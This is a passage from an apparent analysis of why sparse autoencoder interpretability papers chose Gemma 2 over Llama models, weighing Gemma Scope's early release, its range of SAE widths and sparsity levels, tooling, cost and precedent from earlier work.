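| *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature* | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 1.7B | Llama Scope for Llama, Qwen-Scope for Qwen |
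| *Behavioral Compositionality* | Llama 3.1 8B, three sizes of Gemma 3, GPT-2 Small, Pythia 70M and Mistral 7B | Llama Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and others |
| *ScopeSAE* | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Trained its own |

Six papers are too few to estimate what share of papers use each model, but the methods papers are informative because they trained their own SAEs and could have used almost any open model. Two of them used Gemma 2 2B, more than two years after its release. *Shaped SAEs* trained 40 SAEs on Gemma alone, covering two kinds of SAE, two layers, two widths and five values of $K$, which is much easier with a small model. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders* worked at layer 12, where Gemma Scope has its widest range of SAEs, used several of them as a baseline, and ran a 113-task probing test. On Llama 3.1 8B it would have had fewer public SAEs to compare with, and on Llama 3.2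 1B hardly any with a known training recipe.

*ScopeSAE* shows that habit also leads researchers to choose Llama. It took its range of layers from RouteSAE, an earlier method it compares itself with. Once a group publishes results on a model, the next group has a reason to use the same one, because otherwise it has to rerun the older method. Gemma 2 benefited from this more than Llama because more of the early comparisons used Gemma.

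Gemma Scope's 90-day lead over Llama Scope could not by itself explain choices made two years later, but it could matter if people used that time to build resources that others then relied on. To some extent they did, with Wu's tutorial and the ARENA exercises. The two benchmarks came out in early 2025, after Llama Scope, but their developers had probably chosen their models months before. If OpenMOSS had released its suite in July 2024, some of that work might well have been on Llama.

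Coverage of every layer therefore explains little about why researchers chose Gemma 2 after October 2024. The evidence is much stronger for the choice of widths and sparsity levels, because researchers gave it as a reason and Llama Scope never offered it. The timing provides similarly strong evidence for the influence of standards set by early work, though mostly in papers about methods. Tools and low cost come next. There is good evidence that each made work easier, but little that either changed anyone's choice of model. DeepMind's support seems to have mattered mainly through the tools and the early start, and there is almost no evidence that researchers chose Gemma 2 for better SAE quality.
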